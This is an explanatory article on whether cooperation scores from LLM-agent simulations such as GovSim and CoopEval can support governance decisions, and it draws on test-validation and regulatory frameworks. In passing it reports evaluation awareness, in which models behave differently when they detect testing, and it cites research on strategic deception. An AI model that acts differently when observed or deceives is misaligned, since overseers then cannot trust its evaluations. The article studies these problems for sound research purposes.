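# Validating simulated cooperation metrics before using them in AI governance

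## What simulated cooperation metrics measure

A simulated cooperation metric is a number that researchers compute from the behaviour of AI agents in a simulation and read as a sign of how cooperative those agents are. The agents are usually large language models (LLMs), the kind of system behind chatbots, each with a written role, a memory of past events and a limited set of moves. Researchers put several of them into a game, a market or a group that shares a resource, let them act for a number of rounds, and measure how often they cooperated, how much they earned, or how evenly they shared the earnings. Stability metrics measure whether the group or its resource lasted, for example as the share of runs (complete plays of the simulation) that did not collapse.

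Interest in these metrics has grown because AI agents now work alongside one another. *The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du et al., 2025) lists customer service, content moderation and workflow management among the jobs that organisations give to groups of LLM agents. Watching such groups go wrong in real use is slow and expensive, while a simulated year on a shared lake cost about five dollars in model fees in 2024. This makes it tempting to use simulation scores to predict whether AI systems will behave well towards others once people rely on them.

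### Social dilemmas

Most of these simulations use a social dilemma, in which each party gains by defecting but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. The smallest example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time. In *Playing repeated games with large language models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025) had language models play it with the payoffs below. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

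| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 10 |
| **Row player defects** | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

If the column player cooperates, the row player gets 8 for cooperating and 10 for defecting. If the column player defects, the row player gets 0 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. The row player gets more by defecting in either case, so two players who both reason this way get 5 each, when they could have had 8 each by both cooperating.

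Repetition changes the game because a player can punish a defection in later rounds. The effect depends on whether the players know when the game ends. If they know it lasts exactly ten rounds, no move in round ten can affect later play, so a purely self-interested player defects there. Cooperating in round nine can't change that, so the player defects in round nine too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. When the players don't know the length, this reasoning has no last round to start from, and conditional cooperation can benefit a self-interested player.

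Akata and colleagues told the models that they would play ten rounds. One opponent was a simple program that defected in round one and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 cooperated in round one, got nothing, and then defected in every remaining round, earning 90 points. If it had cooperated from round two on, it would have earned 72, but the pair together would have had 154 points instead of 100. This play therefore ranks high on a metric that counts GPT-4's own points and low on one that counts cooperative moves. The behaviour also depended on the prompt. GPT-4 started cooperating again when the researchers added that other players sometimes make mistakes.

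Shared-resource games involve the same conflict, but with more players and over a longer time. When several people fish one lake, whoever catches an extra ton keeps it, but everyone has fewer fish to catch later. The ecologist Garrett Hardin called the resulting ruin the tragedy of the commons in 1968. The political economist Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that avoided it through their own rules, monitoring and sanctions.

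### GovSim, step by step

The best-known simulation of this kind with language models is GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), introduced in *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024). In its fishing version, five agents, all running on the same model, share a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. A run lasts up to twelve months, and each month goes as follows.

1. Every agent reads the rules, its memories and the current stock, and privately names a catch between 0 and 100 tons.
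2. The program takes all the catches out at once. If the agents ask for more than the lake holds, it hands out the fish unit by unit at random.
3. A moderator, cast as the mayor, announces who caught what. The agents then talk in a group chat, where they can propose limits, bargain or complain, and each notes down what it wants to remember.
4. The remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons.

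If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses and fishing ends. The instructions tell each agent to optimise its income "in the long run over many months". They don't say that the run lasts twelve months, so agents can't reason backward from a known last round. Two other versions use the same arithmetic with sheep on a pasture and factories on a river.

The central quantity is the sustainability threshold, the largest total catch that still lets the stock recover by the next month. With $h(t)$ for the stock in month $t$ and $g$ for the growth factor, Piatti and colleagues define it as

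$$f(t) = \max\{x : g\,(h(t)-x) \ge h(t)\}.$$

Since the fish double, $g = 2$ and the threshold is half the stock. The agents can sustainably catch 50 tons, or 10 each, when the lake is full, and 30 tons in total when it holds 60 tons of fish.

From each run Piatti and colleagues compute several numbers, on the ground that no single one can describe the outcome of such a game:

- Survival time is the number of months for which the stock stays above 5 tons.
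- Survival rate is the share of runs that reach the full twelve months.
- Gain is the total catch of one agent, $R_i$.
- Efficiency is the group's total catch as a share of the best sustainable catch, which is $12 \times 50 = 600$ tons. It cannot exceed 100%.
- Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality that economists use for incomes. For $n$ agents it is $1 - \frac{\sum_i\sum_j |R_i - R_j|}{2n\sum_i R_i}$.
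- Over-usage is the share of individual catches that exceed the sustainability threshold.

An invented run shows how these metrics behave. In month one, four agents catch 10 tons each and the fifth catches 20, so 40 tons remain and double to 80. The same catches in month two leave 20 tons, which double to 40. In month three, the four catch 5 tons each and the fifth catches 18. The remaining 2 tons are too few even after doubling, so the lake collapses. Survival time is three months. The four restrained agents have 25 tons each and the fifth has 58, a total of 158, so efficiency is 158/600, or 26%. To calculate equality, four pairs of agents differ by 33 tons, and the double sum counts each pair twice, giving 264. Dividing by $2 \times 5 \times 158 = 1580$ gives a Gini coefficient of 0.17 and an equality of 83%.

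The table compares this run with two others, one in which everybody catches 10 tons every month and one in which everybody catches only 2.

| Invented run | Survival time | Total catch | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All catch 10 tons | 12 months | 600 tons | 100% | 100% |
| One overfishes | 3 months | 158 tons | 26% | 83% |
| All catch 2 tons | 12 months | 120 tons | 20% | 100% |

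The timid group has a perfect survival record and still gets less out of the lake than the group that destroyed it. Equality is just as easy to misread. The formula would give 20%, not zero, even if one of five agents took everything, and a group can score high on equality after using up its resource. In the GovSim results, Claude 3 Haiku had an equality of 91% although its agents used up the whole resource in the first month of every run.

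Over-usage is riskier to compute from the published definitions than efficiency or equality, because the paper uses $f(t)$ in two ways. The over-usage formula compares one agent's catch with $f(t)$ as the threshold for the whole group, but a prompt that asks agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted alike uses $f(t)$ as a limit per person. If five agents each take 20 tons from a full lake, they empty it. Over-usage is then zero under the group threshold of 50 tons, because no single agent exceeds it, but 100% under a limit of 10 tons per person.

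In 2024 the best model, GPT-4o, kept the resource from collapsing in 53% of runs, and eight of the thirteen models in the main results never did. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) re-examined this gap between large and small models. Those figures are out of date. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight newer models in a variant of the fishing game, and 72.5% of the runs in its standard condition lasted all twelve rounds. Agents in this variant must also eat, and any agent that cannot cover seven units a round from its catch and savings drops out for good. If survival means that the run lasts and nobody starves, the figure for the same runs is 52.5%. Anyone who quotes a survival rate therefore has to say how survival was defined. Merging the numbers into a composite, as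 Kulshreshtha and colleagues do with System Health, makes such choices harder to see.

### Whom the agents stand for

Researchers use these simulations for two purposes that need different evidence, and often do not say which one they intend. Some studies use AI agents in place of people, to learn about human groups without recruiting participants. Others treat the agents as samples of AI systems that are or will be in use.

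*Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?* (2025) uses the term "substitution thesis" for the idea that if agents can emulate people, they can replace them as research participants. Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*. They reran a large Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, in which each person had played against several neighbours in a network, using nine language models on the same networks. The closest model, a version of Llama 4, reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the plateau that followed. On the grid-shaped network, its agents cooperated in 29% of rounds on average, compared with 37% for the people. But the people differed far more from one another, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points, compared with 7 for the agents. The agents also followed a different rule on that network.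 After a round in which they had defected, having more cooperative neighbours changed their likelihood of cooperating in the opposite direction from people's. Such a model might be adequate for forecasting average cooperation under nearly the same conditions, but it is a poor guide to what people would do if the incentives changed, because that depends on the rule they follow.

None of this is a problem when a simulation is used to study the AI agents themselves. If GPT-4 retaliates for longer than a person would, that is a finding about GPT-4. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) argue for studying groups of AI agents in their own right and not merely as models of human society. In their view, a valid society of agents needs individual objectives, shared rules, autonomy, and a large population in sustained interaction, and no existing system has all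 four. A simulation of five agents sharing a lake would presumably be too small to qualify.

Developers of simulation software make the same distinction. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas et al., 2025) describes Concordia, a Google DeepMind library for building simulated worlds, and groups its users by motive. "Evaluationists" want to compare AI systems and need standard scenarios, clear scores and equal starting conditions. "Simulationists" want to model the real world and need fidelity. One library can serve both groups, but showing that a scenario compares AI systems fairly does not show that it resembles the real world.

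In practice, the purposes overlap. Piatti and colleagues present GovSim as a benchmark for LLM cooperation and as a possible platform for testing theories of human psychology. In the keynote abstract *Testing LLM cooperation in Multi-Agent Simulation*, Jin, one of GovSim's creators, asks what happens when "personas" have to cooperate, then reports that models with advanced reasoning exploit others in ways that people typically avoid. That result is a failure of the simulation if the personas represent people, but a warning about AI systems if the personas represent those systems.

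Some validation problems arise whatever the researcher's purpose. The program may contain errors, results vary from run to run, and the score may track something other than cooperation. Seemingly incidental details can also drive the outcome. Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, point to the wording of roles, the order in which agents act and the information each one sees, and warn that a simulation can be "internally consistent" yet "externally misleading". They write about agents that stand in for people, but their argument also applies to agents that don't.

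Simulations about people, in particular, need to be validated against human data. Researchers have often relied on weaker checks. Among the 35 studies that *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) classifies, one of the most common checks was to have human judges, or another language model, rate how believable the agents seemed. Believable agents can still make decisions by the wrong rule, as the network experiment showed.

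When simulated agents represent AI systems rather than people, researchers need to show that the simulations are representative of deployment. The deployed system may run on another version of the model, with different instructions and tools, and interact with people and programs that no simulation included. The model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave differently as a result. Showing that the agents match human behaviour doesn't address these problems. Most governance questions about AI systems concern how the systems themselves will behave, so validating agents against human experiments may not answer them.

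### Verification, validation and validity

Simulation engineers had terms for these problems long before language models existed, and some recent work has adopted those terms. For instance, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) applies an established verification and validation framework to a simulation with LLM actors and adds checks on whether those actors behave coherently.

Verification means checking that the simulation does what its specification says. In GovSim, one would confirm that 40 remaining tons become 80 and that the over-usage code applies the intended threshold. Validation means checking how well the simulation represents the real world for its intended use. A fishing game might represent agents drawing on a common computing budget reasonably well, but a sales negotiation hardly at all. One can therefore validate a simulation only for a particular context of use, meaning the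 exact question it is meant to help answer and its role in answering it.

Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named after. Piatti and colleagues found that models which did well on separate reasoning tests about the shared resource also made it last longer, so a long survival time may partly reflect skill at arithmetic. External validity is the degree to which a result holds under other conditions, for instance with fifty agents instead of five, or with strangers instead of copies of one model. Predictive validity is the degree to which a score forecasts later behaviour in real use. To show that a survival rate has predictive validity, researchers would have to score several systems, deploy them, and find that the high scorers overdraw shared resources less often.

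A score can have one of these qualities without the others. A well-verified lake simulation may still measure skill at arithmetic instead of restraint, and a score that does measure restraint among five copies of one model may not predict how that model treats a customer.

### From a fishing game to a statement about governance

Papers usually move quickly from a simulation result to a cautiously worded claim about deployment. *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) presents a fishing game in which agents receive no explicit table of rewards and have to learn from what happens to them and to others. They may punish one another at a cost, and they vote on a common norm. The main metric is again survival time, here the number of rounds until the fish stock runs down or the first agent starves. Seven models played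 in a poor and a rich environment, from altruistic, selfish and mixed starting points, with ten trials per condition and at most 50 rounds per trial.

In the rich environment, DeepSeek-R1 lasted significantly longer than every other model, while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 typically stopped at around 30 rounds. In the poor environment, the only individual models that differed significantly were GPT-4o and a Llama model. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models have different inductive biases, some more exploratory and others more conservative or altruistic. In their ethics section they go further, stating that the choice of model can bias the norms of a society of agents, "with downstream consequences for fairness, stability, and governance". They add that similar dynamics may arise in AI-mediated platforms and markets, and in the abstract they present such analysis as a guide to designing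 deployed systems.

Each sentence is hedged, and the paper lists the single resource, the narrow set of rules and the sensitivity to prompts among its limitations. Still, the sentences cover more than the paper measured. It measures stability, at least inside the game, but does not measure fairness separately. Its two measures of success are survival time and efficiency. Efficiency ignores how the agents divided the catch, and survival time reflects an uneven division only if it leaves somebody to starve. Altruism also fits the metric awkwardly, because some altruistic groups in the rich environment caught too little and starved, which the metric records as collapse.

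In the paper's validation step, the simulation reproduces known findings about people, such as the decline in cooperation once punishment stops. But the agents in that step followed simple numerical rules. The language models that replaced them judge violations in words and do not copy their neighbours' strategies by formula, so the match with human findings may not hold for them. Even if it did, it would support a claim about people, while the ethics section is about AI systems in use, which the study did not observe.

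Kulshreshtha and colleagues are another example. They put one uncooperative agent among four in GovSim and found that the resource often collapsed within a few rounds. They describe their framework as providing essential tools for developing systems "suitable for enterprise deployment". Like Gupta and colleagues, they list the simple environments and small groups as limitations.

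## Stating the claim and how much proof it needs

Nobody can check whether a system is "suitable for enterprise deployment" until somebody specifies what it will do once deployed and what would count as failure. Validation therefore starts before anyone looks at a score, when the people who want to use the simulation write down the claim they hope to make, the decision that depends on it, and the consequences if the claim is wrong.

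### From "cooperative" to a testable claim

A hypothetical manufacturer has six factories. Each factory uses 100 chips a week and has an AI purchasing agent that orders them from a shared warehouse. The warehouse starts the quarter with 600 chips and receives 620 more each week, so it never runs out if the agents order only what their factories need. But each agent has a reason to order more, because a private reserve protects its factory against late deliveries. If three of the agents order 150 chips a week, the warehouse can't fill every order in week five, and a factory that ordered only what it needed may have to stop production.

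A human buyer now approves every order, and the firm wants to know whether it can drop this step. A project team simulates the warehouse with six copies of the model. In 50 runs of 13 weeks each, the warehouse never runs out of stock. The team reports that "the agents are cooperative" and recommends letting them order without approval.

Suppose that a stoppage costs $300,000 and that the buyer's approval costs $15,000 a quarter. If the buyer would catch any dangerous over-ordering, dropping the approval pays only when the chance of a stoppage is below 15,000/300,000, or 5% a quarter. That gives the firm a threshold, and it can now replace "the agents are cooperative" with a claim that could turn out to be false:

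> These six agents have a less than 5% chance of stopping a factory by over-ordering during three months of normal demand, if they keep their present model, instructions and tools and act without human approval.

This claim is much narrower than the team's sentence. It doesn't cover a new version of the model or a quarter in which the supplier delivers late. It also doesn't cover the agents' motives. They may hold back because their instructions tell them to or because they are good at arithmetic, and the firm doesn't need to know which for this decision. It would need to know before making any claim about how the same agents would treat a customer.

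One quarter of real use would barely test the claim, because even if the true chance of a stoppage were 30%, the quarter would have a 70% chance of passing without one. So the firm should also predict something it can check more often. If each of the six agents orders 110 chips a week, together they take 660, which is 40 more than the warehouse receives, and the reserve of 600 can cover that shortfall for all 13 weeks. The firm can therefore predict that no agent will order more than 110 chips in any week, which gives it 78 orders to check each quarter.

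### The chain from simulated play to a decision

Educational testers have long dealt with this kind of problem. An examiner sees a student answer forty questions and has to decide whether to let that student practise medicine. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, argues that we validate a proposed interpretation or use of the scores, never the test itself. The examiner should lay out the claim as an argument, with every inference and assumption needed to get from the answers to the conclusion, and then ask how plausible each one is. More ambitious claims are more useful, but they need more support.

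The argument has four links, which Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, use for tests of how well people work with AI assistants. Scoring leads from an observed performance to a score. Generalisation leads from the score on these tasks to performance on all similar tasks, extrapolation from there to performance in real life, and the last link to a decision. For the purchasing agents, the chain looks like this:

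| Link | What the firm has to assume | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A run without a shortage reflects restraint by the agents | Hand-checked stock calculations; runs with scripted hoarders, which should empty the warehouse |
| Generalisation | The 50 runs represent similar simulated quarters | More runs, with other demand patterns and other wordings of the instructions |
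| Extrapolation | The agents order in real use as they do in the simulation | Orders from a supervised trial in the real warehouse |
| Decision | Given this behaviour, dropping approval is the right choice | Costs of both kinds of error, side effects, and a comparison with other options |

The scripted hoarders in the first row matter because a warehouse can also avoid a shortage just by having so much stock that it can't run out. If it lasts 13 weeks even when these programs order 150 chips at every turn, we can't learn anything about the agents from the lack of a shortage.

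The number of runs limits how strong a claim about generalisation can be. If the true chance of a shortage is $p$, then $n$ independent runs all pass with probability $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 5.8\%$, all 50 runs would still pass about one time in twenty. At the usual 95% confidence level, the team's result therefore does not rule out a rate above the firm's threshold. Ruling out a rate of 5% or more would have taken 59 clean runs, and ruling out 1% or more would have taken 299. Even then the result would cover only one simulated setting. Peh and colleagues report that the most important finding from performance tests of people is how much a person's score depends on the tasks they get, so a dependable score requires many tasks. If agents are similar in this respect, 299 runs of one scenario are less informative than they seem.

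Extrapolation is usually the weakest link when the test is a simulation. Cook and Hatala (2016), in *Validation of educational assessments*, apply Kane's chain to simulators that test doctors and nurses, and point out that hardly anyone cares how a trainee performs in a simulator for its own sake. Evidence for this link can come from the realism of the setting, a comparison of experts with novices, or, most directly, the correlation between simulator scores and performance at work. In the purchasing example, testing this correlation would mean checking whether versions of the agents that over-order in the simulation also over-order in the warehouse.

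A score can pass these three links and still be a bad basis for a decision. Cook and Hatala give the example of the blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), which is highly reliable and strongly associated with prostate cancer. Doctors no longer widely recommend it for screening, because it often gives false alarms and because treating the cancers it finds often doesn't help the patient, but it is still useful for monitoring patients after treatment. Kane argues that support for an interpretation does not justify every use of it, and that rejecting a use does not refute the interpretation. The purchasing agents might really be restrained, and the firm might still keep its buyer because the buyer also notices when the supplier sends faulty chips.

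Cook and Hatala recommend writing the argument twice. Before collecting evidence, evaluators list as many assumptions as they can, rank them by how doubtful they are, and plan tests for the most doubtful ones. Afterwards, they compare their findings with what they expected and write the final argument, which the people who will rely on the score can accept or reject. The ranking keeps evaluators from concentrating on evidence that is easy to collect. For an AI simulation, that usually means more runs, which cannot justify a doubtful extrapolation.

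A claim can also cover only part of the chain. *Preliminary validity evidence for a platform-specific assessment tool* (2026) presents a checklist for scoring how well staff set up a surgical robot. The paper reports good support for scoring and generalisation, partial support for extrapolation and little for the decision link. It concludes that the checklist is fit for giving trainees feedback but not yet for accrediting them. The purchasing team could narrow its claim in the same way. Its 50 runs might be enough for choosing between two versions of the agents' instructions, where a mistake would do little harm and a human buyer still approves the orders.

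### Exploratory, mechanism and policy claims

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose that stronger claims from language model simulations should require more proof, and they distinguish three levels. The proof is a robustness audit, a planned set of changes to the simulation that shows whether its conclusion still holds. They found that in one model, reformatting the agents' personas alone changed the cooperation rate by 76 percentage points.

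An exploratory claim is that something can happen or is worth studying further. For example, the purchasing team could claim that six agents can share a warehouse without quotas. Ye and colleagues ask for only modest evidence for such claims, but the researcher should still show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random seed or model.

A mechanism claim explains why an outcome occurs, for example that the warehouse stays stocked because each agent can see what the others have ordered. Supporting such a claim requires checking the agents' specification, memory and interactions, as well as how the environment works and how the outcome is measured. In this example, the researchers would also have to hide the orders and see whether shortages appear. Fifty runs without shortages when orders are visible are no evidence for the explanation, since the agents might have done just as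 well without seeing the orders.

A policy claim is about what somebody should do, and it requires the strictest audit because readers may take simulated effects for reliable predictions. "The firm can drop human approval" is a policy claim, and so is "the agents are cooperative" in a report that recommends dropping approval. How strict the audit must be depends on how people will use the claim, so mild wording doesn't lower the requirement.

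The standard is also higher for more open-ended simulations and for higher-stakes domains, such as public health and financial markets. A game with fixed payoffs is easier to audit than a simulated social network in which agents post whatever they like. Ye and colleagues don't quantify any of this, and they note that the field has no shared standard for how much robustness each level requires. They also concede that no study can vary everything, so they advise focusing on the design choices most likely to produce the result by accident and reporting which ones remain untested.

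Their proposal covers simulations of human groups, so using it for AI agents is an extension. The objection that language models are not people, which Ye and colleagues discuss, does not apply here because the purchasing agents stand only for themselves. But a robustness audit mostly tests Kane's second link, generalisation. A result can hold in every variant of the simulation and still fail in the warehouse if all the variants lack something the warehouse has. A policy claim about deployed agents therefore needs both the strictest audit and evidence from real use.

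### Context of use and model risk in medical devices

Regulators have had to decide how far to trust simulations in fields where errors can injure people. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set out its approach for medical device makers in *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which builds on V&V 40, a 2018 standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. The FDA's recommendations are not legally binding.

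The process has nine steps. Three define how the company will use the simulation and how risky that use is, three plan the evidence, and three cover carrying out the plan, judging the results and writing the report. The FDA scientist Pras Pathmanathan explained the steps in the FDA's webinar on the guidance (2024), using the example of a metal implant that might crack.

The company first states the question of interest, which has to be about the real world, not the model. For example, it could ask whether the implant resists fatigue fracture under the worst radial loads that engineers expect. "Is the device safe?" is too broad. The company then states the context of use, meaning what the simulation and other evidence will each contribute to the answer. For the implant, simulated stresses and physical fatigue tests might be used together to estimate how much load the device can bear.

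The third step is to assess model risk, which is the possibility that the simulation leads to a wrong decision and that the wrong decision does harm. It has two parts:

- Model influence is how much weight the simulation carries compared with other evidence. It is low if animal tests will also bear on the question and high if the simulation is the only source.
- Decision consequence is what happens if the answer is wrong, from a minor inconvenience to death. Pathmanathan stressed that this part has nothing to do with the model. One can assess it from the question alone.

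Higher risk calls for more rigorous evidence. V&V 40 divides the evidence into "credibility factors", and *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* counts 23 of them. One is the number of physical samples that engineers test against the simulation, which ranges from one through several to a statistically meaningful number. A company with medium model risk might justify the middle level. Before doing the work, it should also explain why the planned evidence would be enough, and it can ask the FDA to comment on the plan. Explaining this in advance makes it harder to decide afterwards that whatever the tests showed was sufficient.

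For the purchasing agents, the question of interest is whether over-ordering will stop a factory once nobody approves the orders. The project team used the simulation as its only evidence, so the simulation's influence is as high as it can be. The consequence is a loss of $300,000, or something much worse if one of the factories makes ventilators for hospitals. The firm can't do much about the consequence, but it can reduce the influence. If it first runs a supervised trial in the warehouse or caps every order at 110 chips, a flawed simulation can do less damage, and the firm needs less proof that the simulation is right.

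A participant in the webinar asked whether a company could get a device of the highest risk class approved on simulation alone. Finn Donaldson, who leads an FDA review team, answered that this was possible in theory but "a hard road to travel", because influence and consequence would both be near their maximum. The panel also said that no formula turns the evidence into a credibility score. Instead, the company argues in writing that its evidence is adequate, and reviewers judge the argument. The FDA's *Credibility of Computational Models Program* lists the lack of frameworks for that overall judgement and the lack of complete worked examples among its unsolved problems.

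### Simulation evidence for automated vehicles

The European Union is stricter about simulations of driverless vehicles, and its rules are binding. They are in Part 4 of Annex III to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs type-approval, the official permission that a vehicle type needs before it can go on sale. Manufacturers who want to use simulations as evidence have to document the following:

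- **Scope.** They describe what the simulation is for, which assumptions it rests on, and which driving scenarios and parameter ranges it covers.
- **Data records.** They keep a record of the data behind the simulation and of its outputs. They store every software version that produced evidence and must be able to trace each result to its version and set-up.
- **Verification.** They test the code for errors, estimate numerical errors, and search widely for combinations of inputs that make the simulation behave unrealistically.
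- **Sensitivity analysis.** They vary the model's parameters to find out which ones affect the results most.
- **Comparison with the real world.** They choose measures that exist both in the simulation and on the road, and compare the two statistically.
- **An accuracy threshold.** They set the required agreement while analysing the simulation, before the validation that has to meet it, and justify why the remaining error is acceptable for the purpose. The regulation itself contains no figure.
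- **Uncertainty.** They estimate the uncertainty in the inputs, the parameters and the structure of the model, calculate how it affects the results, and add safety margins where it is large.

How much of this applies to a given tool depends on a "criticality assessment", which weighs the danger to people and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. The FDA's model risk uses nearly the same two quantities. Unlike the FDA, which leaves open the possibility of relying on simulation alone, the EU does not allow type-approval to rest solely on computer simulations. The approval authority must conduct or witness physical tests, including lane keeping and collision avoidance where they apply to the vehicle.

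These requirements were still the same in late 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March, mainly to prepare for automated valet parking in unlimited numbers. It added an annex on parking and revised some definitions. In Annex III, it replaced a diagram of distances at turnings and crossings and a paragraph on arrangements with suppliers and other partners, but it did not change Part 4.

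### How far the analogy holds

Neither set of rules applies to purchasing agents. The FDA's guidance covers simulations built on first principles, such as the laws of physics, and explicitly excludes stand-alone statistical and machine-learning models, including the kind that runs these agents. An engineer can check a stress calculation against an equation that holds for all metal implants, but there is no known equation for what a language model will order in a given week.

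Many simulations combine the two kinds. Pathmanathan recommended separating their parts as far as possible, then applying the guidance to the physics and other methods to the machine learning. A cooperation simulation divides in much the same way. The warehouse is simple arithmetic, so the firm can verify it almost completely, but the agents need different methods. The FDA has started to develop some for AI models used in its own decisions. Its January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence To Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, proposes a seven-step process. According to Citeline's *Artificial Intelligence*, the process again begins with the question of interest and the context of use, but it covers only decisions about drugs. For medical devices that contain generative AI, the FDA (2026) was still asking the public in August how it should assess risk and evaluate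 the devices before sale.

Software-in-the-loop testing, from the vehicle rules, is a better comparison. Engineers run the vehicle's actual software, or something very close to it, in a simulated environment. The purchasing simulation can be of this type if the firm uses the same model, instructions and tools that it will later deploy. The agents are then the real ones, and the firm needs to validate their simulated surroundings, including the demand, the deliveries and the messages they receive. The project team's six copies of a bare model would not qualify. Even with the right agents, evaluation awareness remains a problem, unlike in tests of a brake controller.

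Some of the technical requirements apply only partly to language models. Sensitivity analysis assumes that an input can be changed slightly, say by making the road 2% more slippery. Instructions in words have no such scale, and as the reformatted personas showed, a change that looks trivial to a person can be large for the model. The EU also requires that manufacturers be able to rerun a simulation with random elements and get exactly the same result. A firm that rents its model from another company may be unable to do this, in which case it should at least record every message and order so that others can trace what happened. It must also expect its evidence to go out of date. Peh and colleagues, who measure how often an AI can pass a test question without human help, hold that one must repeat the measurement after any change of model.

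The largest gap is in the comparison with the real world. Driving has physical outcomes that mean the same thing in a simulation and on a test track. One is time to collision, the distance to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. If a car is 30 metres behind another and gaining 10 metres a second, the time to collision is three seconds. The EU rules also give a baseline for the final judgement, defining a risk as "unreasonable" if it is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Cooperation has no comparable unit of measurement. Two evaluators can watch the same six agents and disagree about whether they cooperated, because one measures the shared stock and the other counts broken promises.

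The purchasing claim avoids much of this difficulty because it is about chips and stoppages, which the firm can count in both the simulation and the warehouse. The firm can also use a baseline by comparing the agents with the human buyers who placed the orders before them. This is a good reason to state governance claims in terms of such quantities wherever possible. But some of the claims people most want to make, such as that a group of agents is fair or trustworthy, can't be measured by counting stoppages. Evaluators have to choose and defend a measure for those claims before they can set an accuracy threshold.

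## Does the score measure cooperation, and is that cooperation ethical?

Measuring cooperation requires first deciding what counts as cooperation. Psychologists have a similar problem with personality traits, which they can only infer from noisy signs such as questionnaire answers, and in the 1950s they developed the idea of construct validity to deal with it. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) applies the idea to AI tests, where a score on a mathematics benchmark is only a sign of whether a system can do mathematics.

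### Rival explanations of a high score

"Cooperation" can mean an outcome, in which a group does better than it would if everybody defected, or a disposition, which is an agent's tendency to accept a loss when others gain more from it. Evidence of the outcome is enough to support the claim about the warehouse, but a claim about how the same agents will treat customers requires evidence of the disposition.

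An agent can get a high cooperation score without being disposed to cooperate, so evaluators should list the other possible explanations for a high score and design a test for each.

| Rival explanation | What happens in the warehouse | Test | Result that supports the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic incompetence | The agent hasn't noticed that hoarding would protect its factory | Offer it extra chips that nobody else needs | It leaves them, although its instructions reward a larger reserve |
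| Familiarity | The agent recognises a textbook commons problem and gives the textbook answer | Keep the incentives but change the story and the numbers | Restraint disappears in the unfamiliar version |
| Obedience to the prompt | The instructions mention fairness or the long run | Remove that sentence, or reverse it | Orders follow the sentence |
| Wording of the scenario | The agent reacts to a word such as "community" | Change or add words that carry no information about the incentives | Orders change |

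Incompetence is an especially unreliable source of restraint because a better model may not have it. An agent that hasn't worked out the value of a private reserve will order 100 chips a week and look restrained, but its successor may work it out in the first week. The same test is easy to build for the Prisoner's Dilemma by having the agent choose between 8 and 10 points for itself while the other player gets 8 either way. If an agent told to maximise its points still takes 8, its choice helps nobody, so its restraint in the real dilemma may not be a sacrifice either.

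When evaluators compare several models, they should also check that the ranking doesn't just reflect size or general ability. Kearns analysed a large public leaderboard using a standard statistical method for extracting separate abilities from many test scores, and found that the dominant factor mostly tracked model size. A "cooperativeness" factor could also turn out to mostly track model size.

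Deciding whether a rival explanation still stands takes judgement, so more than one person should do it. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of dangerous properties, including strategic deception. Three of them independently rated each study against a fixed list of questions, such as whether a test captured real deception or just memorised text, and they used the majority rating. The result still depended on how strict the raters were. They would have rated the claim that models understand their own situation "highly implausible" with strict scoring and "weakly plausible" with generous scoring. Evaluators of a cooperation metric should likewise publish their questions and individual ratings, so that readers can see how much the result depends on the raters.

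### CoopEval: the same games under different rules

If a model cooperates when the rules reward it and defects when they don't, we learn something about the rules. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this systematically in six models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash, counted twice because it ran with and without step-by-step reasoning. Every model was prompted to maximise its own points.

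The models played the Prisoner's Dilemma and three other social dilemmas. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to pay into a pot that benefits everyone. In the trust game, the first player decides whether to invest and the second decides whether to share the returns. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from \$2 to \$5. Both receive the lower price, but whoever named it gets \$2 extra and the other loses \$2. Each player therefore does better by naming \$1 less than the other than by matching them, and players who follow this reasoning to the end get \$2 each instead of \$5.

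Tewolde and colleagues then added one of four mechanisms, meaning rules that can make cooperation pay:

- With repetition, the same players meet again. After each round there is an 80% chance of another one, and players see what happened in the last three.
- With reputation, players meet a new partner each round and see that partner's recent history. In a second version, they also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved.
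- With mediation, players may hand their move to a mediator whose plan is public. It might cooperate if everyone has handed over their move and defect otherwise.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does.

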